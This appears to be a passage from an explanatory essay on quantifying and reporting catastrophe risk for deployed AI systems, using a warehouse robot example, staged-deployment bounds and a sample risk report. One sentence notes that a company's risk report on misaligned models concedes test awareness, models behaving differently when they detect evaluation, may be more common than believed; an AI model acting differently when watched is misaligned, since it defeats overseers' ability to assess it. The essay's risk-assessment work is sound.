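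Staged deployment uses each period without a catastrophe to justify a longer one. Bishop and colleagues start from the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, so that p is exactly 0, and assume the least favourable distribution for the remaining probability. For a 95 percent chance of no catastrophe while total exposure doubles, the initial probability of having no fault has to be 82 percent. For a 90 percent chance it has to be 67 percent, and for a 99 percent chance it has to be 96 percent. Ten doublings would take the warehouse from 10,000 episodes to about 10 million. If the robot has an 82 percent chance of being faultless, the risk of a catastrophe over all ten doublings is at most 18 percent, rather than the 50 percent obtained by adding ten risks of 5 percent.

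How long a safe record justifies further deployment also depends on the size of the fleet. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run safely for two years, which justifies another ten years with the same number of vehicles. If the owners then add ten vehicles a month, the fleet does that much driving in only 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months.

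It is hard to believe that a complex learned policy has a per-episode catastrophe probability p of exactly 0, though Bishop and colleagues consider it plausible for a simple, thoroughly verified safety monitor in a controlled setting. A single catastrophe disproves it. Staged deployment does not increase the expected number of episodes before the first disaster. The warehouse robot still brings down its first rack after 100,000 episodes on average, and people in the aisle bear that risk. But staging gives the owners time to react, whereas a fleet that runs 10 million episodes a day would bring down about 100 racks on the first day.

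A developer can withhold a system without estimating its failure rate or having a working barrier, but this gives up all the benefits of deploying it. Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic based that decision on how much damage attackers could do with the model, so it did not need a failure rate.

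### Reporting an estimate

A report should let readers recalculate the risk for their own use of the system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and lists limitations, including that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. But several claims use words such as "unlikely", which a reader cannot multiply by a number of episodes. For the warehouse robot with the unsuspected sun problem, and no cap, an honest report might contain:

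| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A loaded rack falls into an occupied aisle, at a cost of 1,000,000 |
| Policy and setting | One named version in one building, with no retraining since the test |
| Evidence | 10,000 plain episodes with no catastrophe; 1,000 wet-ramp test episodes with 20 |
| Estimate of p | 0.000004, standard error 0.0000009, assuming no failures away from the ramp |
| 95 percent upper bound without that assumption | 0.0003, from the plain episodes |
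| Source of the situations | Records of how often the ramp is wet; lighting not varied |
| Detection | How staff identified fallen racks, with rates of false alarms and missed accidents |
| Checks | Result of each, including any that the engineers skipped |
| Prior beliefs | None used |
| Planned use | 10 million episodes |
| Catastrophes expected | 40 by the estimate, up to 3,000 by the upper bound |
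| Conditions for withdrawal | Any catastrophe, retraining, or a move to another building |

The true average is 100 catastrophes. If the report gave only the estimate, the owners would expect 40, with a standard error of about 9. The entry about lighting would let a reader who knows the building ask about the sun.
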